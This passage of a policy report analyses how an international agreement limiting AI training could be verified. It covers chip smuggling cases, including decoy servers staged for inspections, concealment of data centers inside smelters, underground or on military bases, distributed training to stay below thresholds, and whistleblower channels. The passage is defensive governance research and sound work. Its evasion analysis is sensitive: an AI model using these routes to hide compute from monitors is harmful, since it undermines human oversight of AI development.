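| Case | Value | Period of the trade | Outcome so far | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million, including attempts | October 2024 to May 2025 | Guilty pleas, October 2025 | False shipping papers, $50 million in transfers from China |
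| Supermicro servers | About $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it allegedly diverted within weeks | 2024 to 2025 | Charges, March 2026 | Messages, false leases, camera footage |
| Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million | 2023 to 2024 | Arrest, October 2026 | Emails, bank records |

Police in Singapore arrested nine people in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people who had allegedly tried to order another $170 million worth of servers through Thai front companies, according to a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which wants stricter controls. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over Nvidia's newer B300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

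It is often unclear how investigators first learned of a scheme. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes how Hao Global and its owner falsified the paperwork and how agents seized more than $50 million in chips and cash across the wider investigation, but not what led them to the scheme. In the Earthmade case, an alleged conspirator had told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 servers in an order had gone on to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The arrest came about two years after the alleged shipments.

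The 27 servers in that one order hold 216 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, they would take 134 days to pass 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the strict agreement proposed by MIRI bans training.

### Decoys in the warehouse

The Supermicro case is the most useful one for a verifier, because inspections took place. Prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the company, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker sold servers to a firm in Southeast Asia that posed as the final customer and passed them on to China. The co-founder pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Supermicro points out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant, and its chief executive has said that the accused deceived the company.

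As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold, started audits and asked whether the customer had enough data center space for everything it was buying. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the accused got the holds lifted, found a "friendly" auditor and answered the question about space with false leases. They also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers for the inspections. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* says that the replicas stood in for the real machines at a company audit in August 2025, and that the conspirators reused some of them to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection that took place that December.

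Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of the servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The Earthmade order works out to about $35,000 per H100, and a smuggled order that Grunewald and Fist describe works out to $50,000. At those prices, $510 million would buy roughly 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. Ten thousand H100s could complete a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days. If the buyers had needed a month to ship and install the servers, a run of that size could have ended in mid-September, three months before the federal inspectors came.

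An inspector who had switched on a random sample of the servers and run a test workload on them would have found the fraud in an afternoon. Counting servers and reading serial numbers is not enough if the party being inspected has had time to prepare.

### What the known cases leave out

The three cases in the table total about $3 billion, which would buy between 60,000 and 85,000 H100s at the same two prices. If the allegations are true, the bottom of the CNAS range looks too low.

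The three cases do not give a reliable detection rate, because the result depends almost entirely on one investigation. If smugglers moved 140,000 chips a year in both 2024 and 2025, the cases would cover 21 to 30 percent of the total, but only 3 to 5 percent without the Supermicro case. Nobody outside the trade knows how many schemes of that size remain undiscovered. Even the higher figure counts chips that investigators traced eventually, while a pact needs investigators to trace them in time.

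The known cases are also skewed. American prosecutors mostly reach people who live in the United States, sell through an American manufacturer or move money through an American bank, so schemes run entirely from abroad are less likely to be among them. Some of the trade may start in the United States. CBS News found that Chinese-owned companies there had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

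The news site The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand of Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. According to the House committee's report, a senior American official later confirmed this to Reuters and said that the chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia. So American intelligence may be able to find a cluster of that size, at least when it belongs to a famous company. According to The Cipher Brief, Nvidia said that it had seen nothing to substantiate reports that smugglers set up "phantom data centers" to deceive it.

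### Profits and penalties

Grunewald and Fist calculate that the profits from three smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded the $55 million BIS could spend on enforcement that year. They estimate that the smugglers could spend more than fifteen times as much on their operations as BIS could on stopping them. One BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

Conspiring to break the export control law carries up to 20 years in prison, and Hao Global faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain. Actual sentences can be much lighter. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reported that a federal court in California sentenced someone convicted of conspiring to export AI chips to one year and one day in prison. The House committee thinks many exporters treat fines as a cost of doing business because the law caps civil penalties at a low level.

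The bigger weakness for a pact is that the penalties fall on brokers, who never stood to gain from the AI system. They go to prison, while the company that ends up with the chips usually loses only the shipments that customs officers catch. Under the payoff model, a pact would have to punish the buyer or the buyer's government to change the decision to cheat.

### The Chinese state's part

Whether the Chinese government tolerates this trade or organizes it matters to a verifier. *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* (Buckley and Barnes, New York Times, November 2026) reported that the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, had been running a campaign for at least two years to obtain advanced chips. A team that answers directly to the minister, Chen Yixin, allegedly helps Chinese companies buy the chips and smuggle them in. The sources are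 unnamed current and former officials from several governments, and the evidence is not public.

American officials also allege that the agency worked with the founder of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, to spy on Nvidia's then chief executive. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed over suspected illegal shipments. Business Standard's *China's intelligence arm ran campaign to acquire advanced AI chips* adds that about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding reportedly went through companies linked to the founder's family or associates, but that the research did not establish whether the military had used the computing power.

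China has dismissed the spying allegations as "pure fabrication". It openly wants to get around the controls, which its officials describe as a blockade. Chen wrote in a Communist Party journal in April that his ministry should deepen the struggle against blockades. Helping a company buy forbidden chips would be consistent with that policy. It would show that the ministry has the people and contacts to do the same under a pact, but not that Beijing breaks agreements it has signed, since China has accepted no limit.

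There is more public evidence of the Chinese military's attempts to obtain chips. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick draw on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the military published over three years. Hundreds of them request advanced American-designed hardware. In July 2024 a military unit sought time on a supercomputer whose supplier could provide Nvidia chips, and in May 2025 a military laboratory sought sixteen H100s. McFaul and Bresnick say that one cannot tell from the documents how many American chips the military uses, and many of the requests require Chinese technology.

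C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* covers universities and research institutes, some with ties to the defense industry. Between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, they bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. These quantities are tiny, and chips requested in a tender may never arrive. Procurement records are still useful because they can be obtained without inspections. But a covert project would have good reason not to publish its orders, so the records probably reveal most about organizations that don't think they have anything to hide.

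### Renting chips in another country

Until recently a Chinese company could use the best American chips without smuggling them, by renting them in a data center abroad, sending its data over the internet and bringing the trained weights home. The House committee cites reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia this way, and that Alibaba trained its Qwen models in Southeast Asia. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised in earlier guidance that the controls did not cover providing computing power as a service, since the provider ships nothing to the customer.

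Washington closed part of this gap in 2026. On 31 May the Commerce Department issued guidance that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favors tougher controls, argues that the government left the point unclear for about a year after it stopped enforcing an earlier rule. Companies that bought chips without a license in that period may keep using them for now.

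The second step was a rule on rented compute, which took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centers count together and that the rule can apply to chips already installed if their use changes. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a license.

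Twelve million units is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is far fewer than ByteDance's 36,000 chips, but 750 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in 39 days. So a limit designed to keep Chinese companies away from the frontier would be far too loose for a halt like MIRI's. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Someone would have to know what the chips were computing to check that exemption.

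The rule may not last in its present form. WilmerHale's lawyers doubt that existing law lets BIS regulate a service provided by foreigners, and BIS had supported a bill to give it that power. China has also complained about the restriction.

Rented compute could be one of the easier routes to monitor under a pact. The chips sit in a commercial building in a third country, and if that country is a party, monitors can visit and ask for the customer list. They would then have to find out who is actually using the chips, since a company can rent through a subsidiary or an intermediary. In a step toward this kind of monitoring, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose the AI chips they import and the power they use.

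### Old stocks and home production

A cheater might not need to smuggle chips if it had enough before the agreement began. DeepSeek trained the models that made it famous on H800s, slightly weakened Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could import legally until October 2023. Lawful imports have since resumed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. The rule caps shipments of each product to China at half of what the maker sells for use in the United States.

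The House committee cites reports that Beijing approved purchases by three companies and that more than 400,000 H200s could reach them, almost three times CNAS's median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. Licensed sales at least create a record of the first buyer. But to find the chips years later, monitors would need records that nobody has yet been required to keep, and an owner who expected an agreement would have time to move some of the chips.

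China's own chips are a different problem, because no foreigner counts them at the factory. American officials estimated that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Memory also limits output. By an estimate in the House committee's report, the HBM that China makes in 2026 would be enough for 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. If China declared only 90 percent of those, it would have 27,500 undeclared chips. Even if each had only half the computing power of an H100, together they would provide more compute than the ten thousand H100s in the earlier example.

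Monitors could check a factory's declared output against the number of silicon wafers it uses, but they would also need to know the yield, the share of chips that work. The House committee quotes yields of 5 to 20 percent for Huawei's chips. A wafer produces four times as many working chips at the top of that range as at the bottom, so monitors would also have to see the test results or count the memory stacks.

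American officials currently have poor access when they check on chipmaking equipment in China. They need permission in advance, which can take weeks or months, and security personnel escort them. New factories can also go unnoticed for some time. Reuters reported that a Shanghai plant was preparing to make advanced chips while it was not yet on the American list of restricted buyers.

Foreign manufacturers have unknowingly made chips for Huawei. In October 2024, researchers found a TSMC component inside a Huawei AI processor, although the United States had barred Huawei from obtaining such components since 2020. TSMC had made nearly three million of them for Sophgo, another Chinese designer, which had ordered them as its own. Grunewald and Fist estimate that two to three million would be enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 910C processors. At Huawei's estimated 2025 output, making that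 many in China would have taken four to six years.

### Sales records, factory counts and location checks

Grunewald and Fist propose that companies notify BIS whenever a restricted chip leaves the United States, moves between foreign countries or changes owner. Under a pact, such a register would let an inspector visit an owner and ask to see particular chips by serial number. It would not cover chips sold before it began unless their owners reported them. Until someone checked, it would also have listed the company in the Supermicro case as the lawful owner of everything it bought.

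Even with good records, someone therefore has to look for customers that make no sense. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists warning signs, such as a buyer that never received such chips before the controls began, or a data center that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run them. Power capacity is hard to fake for long if someone visits, because they can check whether the building has a large enough supply.

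Counting chips at the factory records them before they are dispersed. The United States already requires foundries to do some of this work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out further checks for foundries and packaging companies. The House committee objects that a designer BIS has not approved can still order some advanced chips if they have fewer than 30 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory. Factory counts can also be misattributed. In the Sophgo affair, a monitor at TSMC would have counted the components correctly but attributed them to the wrong company. But a pact that covered every advanced chip, whoever ordered it, would have required Sophgo to present nearly three million components on request, which it could not have done.

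The third remedy is to have the chip itself prove where it is. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip holds and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time this takes sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 600 kilometers away. Signals in optical fiber travel about a third slower, so the chip is probably within 400 kilometers. Several servers in different places can narrow down its position. The replicas in the Supermicro case could not have replied.

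Nvidia is developing software to verify where its chips are, according to The Cipher Brief, and the proposed Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a safeguard of this kind on exported chips. Grunewald and Fist favor the idea because it needs few inspectors and would show which chips had gone missing and who had sold them. A chip that is offline cannot reply, so monitors would have to inspect chips that stayed silent for long, and they would get many false alarms from broken or unplugged machines. A state that held the chips and had good engineers might extract the keys and send replies from another location. A location check also would not have flagged ByteDance's use of rented chips, which were where their owner said they were.

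It would also miss any chip made without the feature, which currently includes China's own chips. An agreement would have to require Chinese designers to build the feature in too, and each side would then have to make sure the other's version had no hidden bypass.

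## Finding hidden computing sites, large and scattered

To train an advanced model, a covert project has to house thousands of chips with enough power and cooling. Monitors can look for the buildings even when the chips have dropped out of the sales records.

### What a large site gives away

The most basic sign of a hidden site is its electricity use. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts (MW) for the chips alone and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, which would be 120 MW for 100,000. At a middle figure of 130 MW, a site with 100,000 H100s would use as much electricity as nearly 120,000 American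 homes. Running at 40 percent of full speed, it would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and would pass 10^26 FLOP in a month.

The largest site of 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, is nearly ten times bigger. It has 1,246 MW for its computing equipment and as much compute as 1.475 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI data centers. Its chips are newer and do more computing per watt. At that efficiency, the compute of 100,000 H100s would need only about 84 MW, so a hidden site of a given capacity gets smaller and harder to find as chips improve.

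Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Most large AI data centers therefore have chillers or cooling towers around them or on their roofs, and satellites can photograph the rows of fans on this equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists backup generators and a substation that connects the site to the grid as two other features that help distinguish these buildings. A warehouse may have as big a roof, but it has trucks and loading bays along its edges instead.

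Construction is also visible. Epoch AI measures the original Colossus site in Memphis at 0.39 square kilometers and Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana at 11. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that sites take 1 to 3.6 years to build up to 1,000 MW. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Monitors could also search old images for sites that a party built before the pact began.

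Based on Epoch AI's average cost figures, a 130 MW site would cost about $5 billion, including $1.6 billion for land, construction and equipment such as transformers and chillers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers have many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could reveal a hidden site. Banks and customs officers may also notice the purchases.

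A computing site also needs technicians on hand to repair the machines. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues explain that common repairs include unplugging and reseating a network part or cleaning dust off a fiber. Network traffic is a weaker sign of a single site, because the site needs very fast cables inside the building but can manage with an ordinary connection to the outside.

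### Measuring a site from above

Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity mainly from its cooling equipment. Its analysts identify the type of cooling in a satellite image and count the units and fans. They then use a statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, to work out how much heat each unit can remove:

power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

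The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter-wide fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document listed almost exactly the same capacity. To turn power into compute, the analysts infer which chips the owner was buying at the time and divide the total power by the power each chip needs.

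Permits are the other main source of information. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often includes the number of generators, the owner's name and even blueprints. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Mistakes about the type of cooling can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet a single one can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

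Finding an unknown site is much harder than measuring a known one. Epoch AI usually starts from a company announcement, a news report or a permit. When it learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county, found freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute (range 30 to 79 percent). A year earlier the figure was about 15 percent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

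That is impressive for a small nonprofit using commercial images, and an intelligence agency could surely do better. But most of the sites belong to companies that announced them, in a country that publishes building permits. A covert project would have no announcements or public permits, so the 46 percent is a poor guide to the chance of finding one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares official claims with satellite images of two sites. In the United Arab Emirates, the company Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100 MW data center in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month shows that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Images from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, show construction yards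 at the site, but the analyst already knew what was being built there when interpreting them.

In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis, where the company had been offered permits for 15 temporary ones. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines. A satellite image showed 12 by October, when the authorities had approved 15. The site's total power could be estimated less precisely from images. Epoch AI's cooling model gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

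The Memphis case resembles treaty monitoring, since outsiders compared what they photographed with a legal limit and the violator backed down. But the photographers already knew where the site was, and American law allowed them to fly over it. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers at unknown locations, because even large ones may look too much like other buildings.

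### Sites built to be hidden

A government could hide a large site underground, on a military base or inside a factory, but each choice would conceal only some of the signs that it exists.

Teague and colleagues studied an extreme case, a data center on the seabed. Satellites would probably miss it once it was running, because currents would spread its heat so widely that the sea surface would warm by less than its temperature naturally varies. Underwater microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers, which usually means inside the other state's territorial waters, and they would pick up a hum much like that of a wind farm or a pumping station. Construction would be much harder to hide, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables the site would need. Technicians also could not easily reach broken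 parts.

For these reasons, Teague and colleagues think a cheater would more likely choose a mine, an excavated cavity or an ordinary industrial building. Technicians can reach machines underground, and the digging can pass for mining, but heat and workers still have to come out. An industrial building is easier still, since trucks and staff come and go there anyway, though monitors may have a better chance of detecting the computing site once it is running.

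A military base already has guards, restricted airspace and a reason to turn visitors away. It may also have its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They think a state could secretly supply hundreds of megawatts to a group of sites, though not easily. Generating power on site keeps it out of the utility's records. But gas turbines, which the photographers counted in Memphis, leave other evidence, including their exhaust stacks and fuel supply.

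A factory that uses a lot of electricity could also hide a data center. The aluminum smelter in Bahrain draws 1,600 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, so a 130 MW data center on the same connection would add only 8 percent. To catch that, monitors would have to compare the electricity a smelter uses with the metal it sells. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions a similar check on a larger scale, in which economists compared China's energy use with its reported growth to see whether officials exaggerated the growth.

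Heat sensors may help expose some disguised data centers. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite that SatVu launched in March 2026, can map heat in detail as fine as 3.5 meters, day and night. It could show that a supposed warehouse is hotter than a warehouse should be. SatVu also plans to monitor steel and cement plants this way, according to DataCentreNews UK, but a data center inside one would be hard to pick out by its heat because the plant itself is hot.

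### One building among thousands

Smaller sites are harder to detect because many more ordinary buildings resemble them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the point where detection breaks down at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. A data center of that size can fit into a building of 2,000 square meters but still needs large cooling equipment, which is unusual on such a small building. At a tenth of that size, the chillers look like those of a hospital or a supermarket. At a hundredth, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter container.

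There is little evidence on how small a data center must be to escape detection. Most of it comes from one image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. None of the owners was known to be hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if an owner did try to hide, monitors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even 10,000 H100s would exceed 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

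Hidden sites are also hard to find because many innocent buildings could be mistaken for them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw hundreds of megawatts, and many factories run day and night.

Suppose that a country has 2,000 buildings with a steady demand above 10 MW, and exactly one of them is a covert AI site. A test, such as a search of satellite images, flags a covert site 90 percent of the time and an innocent building 5 percent of the time. It would flag about 100 innocent buildings, so the chance that any one suspect is the covert site is less than 1 percent. Now suppose that monitors have three such tests, whose errors are independent, and drop a building as soon as one test clears it:

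| Tests applied | Innocent buildings still suspected | Chance that a remaining suspect is the covert site | Chance that monitors have wrongly cleared the covert site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 2 | 5 | 14% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 74% | 27% |

Each additional test reduces false alarms but increases the chance of wrongly clearing the building that holds the hidden site. If monitors can inspect buildings, they should probably stop after two tests and visit the five or six that remain. If they have no right to enter, as in a state outside the pact, they have to either stop early with only weak suspicion or keep testing and accept a greater risk of missing the site.

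The example also assumes that a covert site exists. If monitors thought there was only a one in ten chance of that, a building that all three tests flagged would still be a false alarm about three times out of four. For sites of 0.1 MW, which use as much power as a mid-sized business, the same 5 percent error rate would produce 50,000 false alarms for every million buildings.

### Training on many small sites

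A covert project could avoid needing a large building by dividing a training run among small ones. In the usual form of distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. The sites then have to combine the changes to their copies, which takes a long time over slow links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Over a typical home connection, the sites would need eight days to exchange a single update, and the full run would take 5,000 years.

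Researchers get around this by exchanging updates less often. In DiLoCo, each site trains by itself for up to 500 steps before it shares its changes, which cuts the traffic up to 500-fold. The sites can also compress what they send. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and averaging them wastes some of the work. In the experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern held, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run on one.

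By the end of 2025, the largest models that developers had trained from scratch over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of what the largest models overall had used. But the computation used in these internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest models overall. Under MIRI's agreement, all of these runs would have needed approval, and the biggest used more than half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the ban begins. The largest active network that Epoch AI found was fast enough to reach that threshold in 13 days.

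The technique has continued to improve. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model that its developers trained this way, spent 94.5 percent of the time computing instead of waiting for data. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that a new version of DiLoCo had trained a model across distant sites more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. None of these developers was trying to hide, and a company like Google doesn't need small buildings. If it spread a run over several large sites, monitors could still see each of them.

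### MIRI's simulation and the new memory limit

Rahman's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) describes a simulation of an evader who keeps every site below MIRI's limit of 16 H100s and connects the sites over the internet. The proposed agreement already banned this, but the simulation suggested the ban would have been hard to enforce.

MIRI changed its proposal as a result. It had originally defined a covered cluster, which the owner must register, only by computing speed and the links between machines. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site below the limit could work on a larger model than the drafters had expected. The definition now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to MIRI, with this change an evader would need five times as many sites and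 pay nearly twice as much to train a frontier-scale model.

Rahman's full paper, published in May, found that training over slow links costs about three times as much as training in one place for a run of 10^25 FLOP. A run with ten times as much compute requires more than a hundred times as much spending on hardware. The model is also worse, because each site has little memory and the evader has to use a model that is too small for the amount of training. In the simulation, a well-planned run in one place could match a scattered run with an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP using only about 2 × 10^25.

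In the simulation, a handful of small sites could pass 10^24 FLOP within two years under the original rules. The difficulty of scattered training therefore protects an agreement only if a dangerous model needs far more compute than that. The simulation also extrapolates from much smaller experiments. Rahman chose mostly pessimistic assumptions about how well the training methods would scale, so a real evader might do better than the simulation suggests.

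A state could also choose fewer and larger sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. Each would draw 6 MW, making it too small for satellites to pick out reliably. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that the run would cost 30 percent more than on a single site. The pattern Epoch AI reports suggests it would need 80 percent more compute, although Rahman expects the losses to be smaller for larger models. A government that badly wanted the model could accept either increase. This may be the hardest arrangement for a verifier to deal with, because each site is too small to stand out and running 20 of them doesn't take a huge workforce.

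Every extra site still adds to the risk of exposure. It needs a building, a power supply, deliveries, an internet connection and someone to repair it. If each site independently has a chance q of being noticed during the project, the chance that monitors notice at least one of N sites is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If each site has an independent 1 percent chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one is 18 percent for 20 sites, 63 percent for 100 and almost 100 percent for 1,000. MIRI expects that a secret frontier training run would need tens of thousands of sites under its new rule, and that technicians would visit each one.

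A room with a dozen chips may be legal, and Rahman warns that a regulator who finds one might be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger network. The most promising lead is the traffic between sites, since they have to keep exchanging updates. Inspectors who examined one site's connections might find the others, although encryption would hide what the sites were sending.

Some critics think this contest favors the evader in the long run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses one critic, Mueller, who argues that AI is just distributed computing and that governing it would require total control of the world's computers. The paper warns that if distributed training keeps improving, monitors could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade. Based on Epoch AI's figures, distributed runs would match the largest runs in compute in about five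 and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks will gather enough chips to do this by the end of the decade, but a state would not have to rely on volunteers.

### Insiders

Satellite images can't show what the chips in a building are computing, but some of the people who work there know. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective, and that they can be used to check a wide range of claims, from how many chips a factory makes to what a laboratory is training. Informants have helped expose secret weapons sites before.

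A secret project is more likely to leak when more people know about it. If each person has a 0.2 percent chance per year of telling an outsider, independently of the rest, a project known to 500 people has a 63 percent chance of a leak within a year, while one known to 50 has about a 10 percent chance. AI agents that take over research work could therefore make a project easier to keep secret. Technicians, builders and suppliers may also know about the project, and they may be less loyal to it than its researchers are.

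A pact can make each insider more likely to talk. Wasil and colleagues suggest cash rewards, anonymous channels and legal protection. They cite the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission as an example, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money shared $83 million. MIRI's agreement would also offer incentives and safe harbor to researchers who report secret work.

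Rewards work less well in a country that watches its scientists closely and can punish their families. The same paper therefore proposes that inspectors regularly interview employees in person. If everyone has to attend an interview, nobody attracts suspicion by going, and a nervous employee doesn't have to find a safe way to make contact. Inspectors can also compare the answers of people who should know the same facts. But a government can coach its staff or leave important employees off the interview list. A government that has not joined the pact can also refuse interviews.

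People can leak information to journalists without a treaty, as the news reports about DeepSeek's banned chips show. But human sources can be wrong. A defector may exaggerate to win asylum, a reward may attract invented stories, and a rival government may plant a false one. A tip is most valuable when it includes an address, because monitors can then check it against images, power records and deliveries.

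### Counting chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that monitors should concentrate on chips, which come from fewer than 20 factories, instead of data centers. A state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 of them and link the clusters together. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80 percent of data center power went to non-AI work, so inspectors who tried to visit every data center would waste most of their time and ask to enter many sensitive buildings for no reason.

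The argument is strong for chips that factories have yet to make but weaker for those already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, but about a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for ten sites with 100,000 chips each. To rule out even one such site by counting alone, monitors would have to trace 99.5 percent of all chips, and 99.95 percent to rule out a site with 10,000.

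Wasil and colleagues favor combining verification methods, which they compare to slices of Swiss cheese stacked so that each covers holes in another. Suppose monitors have four methods (satellite images, power records, purchases and human sources), each with a 40 percent chance of exposing a large site in time. If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 percent. In the payoff model used earlier, that is just enough to deter a cheater who would gain 300 from success and lose 50 if caught.

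But the methods may not fail independently. A data center inside a smelter is hard to find in both images and power records. If the disguise defeats those two methods completely, the remaining two have a combined 64 percent chance of finding the site, which is slightly too low to deter even a cheater with a prize of 100. More satellites would not help much against that disguise, but informants and chip records would, because a cheater cannot defeat them by choosing a different building.

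Chip counts and searches also work better together. If the accounts show that 200,000 chips are missing, monitors know that a search is worthwhile and roughly how much power use to look for. If the accounts balance, a suspicious building is less likely to be a hidden data center. The Institute for Progress recommended in August 2026 that American intelligence agencies start building the capability to find hidden sites before any agreement exists, using intercepted communications, informants, satellites and chip accounting. It argues that technical checks on declared data centers are useful only if each side is confident that the other has no large undeclared ones.

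## Checking declared data centers without exposing secrets

Even a party with no hidden sites could break the pact using chips that monitors already know about. A declared data center with 100,000 H100s could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, and its activity during those hours would look no different from outside. Monitors therefore need chip-use verification, which checks what work known AI chips are doing.

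A cheater will choose the route that monitors watch least. Suppose monitors have a 90 percent chance of finding a secret building in time, but only a 30 percent chance of noticing a secret run in a declared data center. The cheater will use the declared data center, where the chance of detection is less than half of what was needed in the payoff model to deter a cheater from seeking a prize of 100.

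### Is the declaration true, and is it complete?

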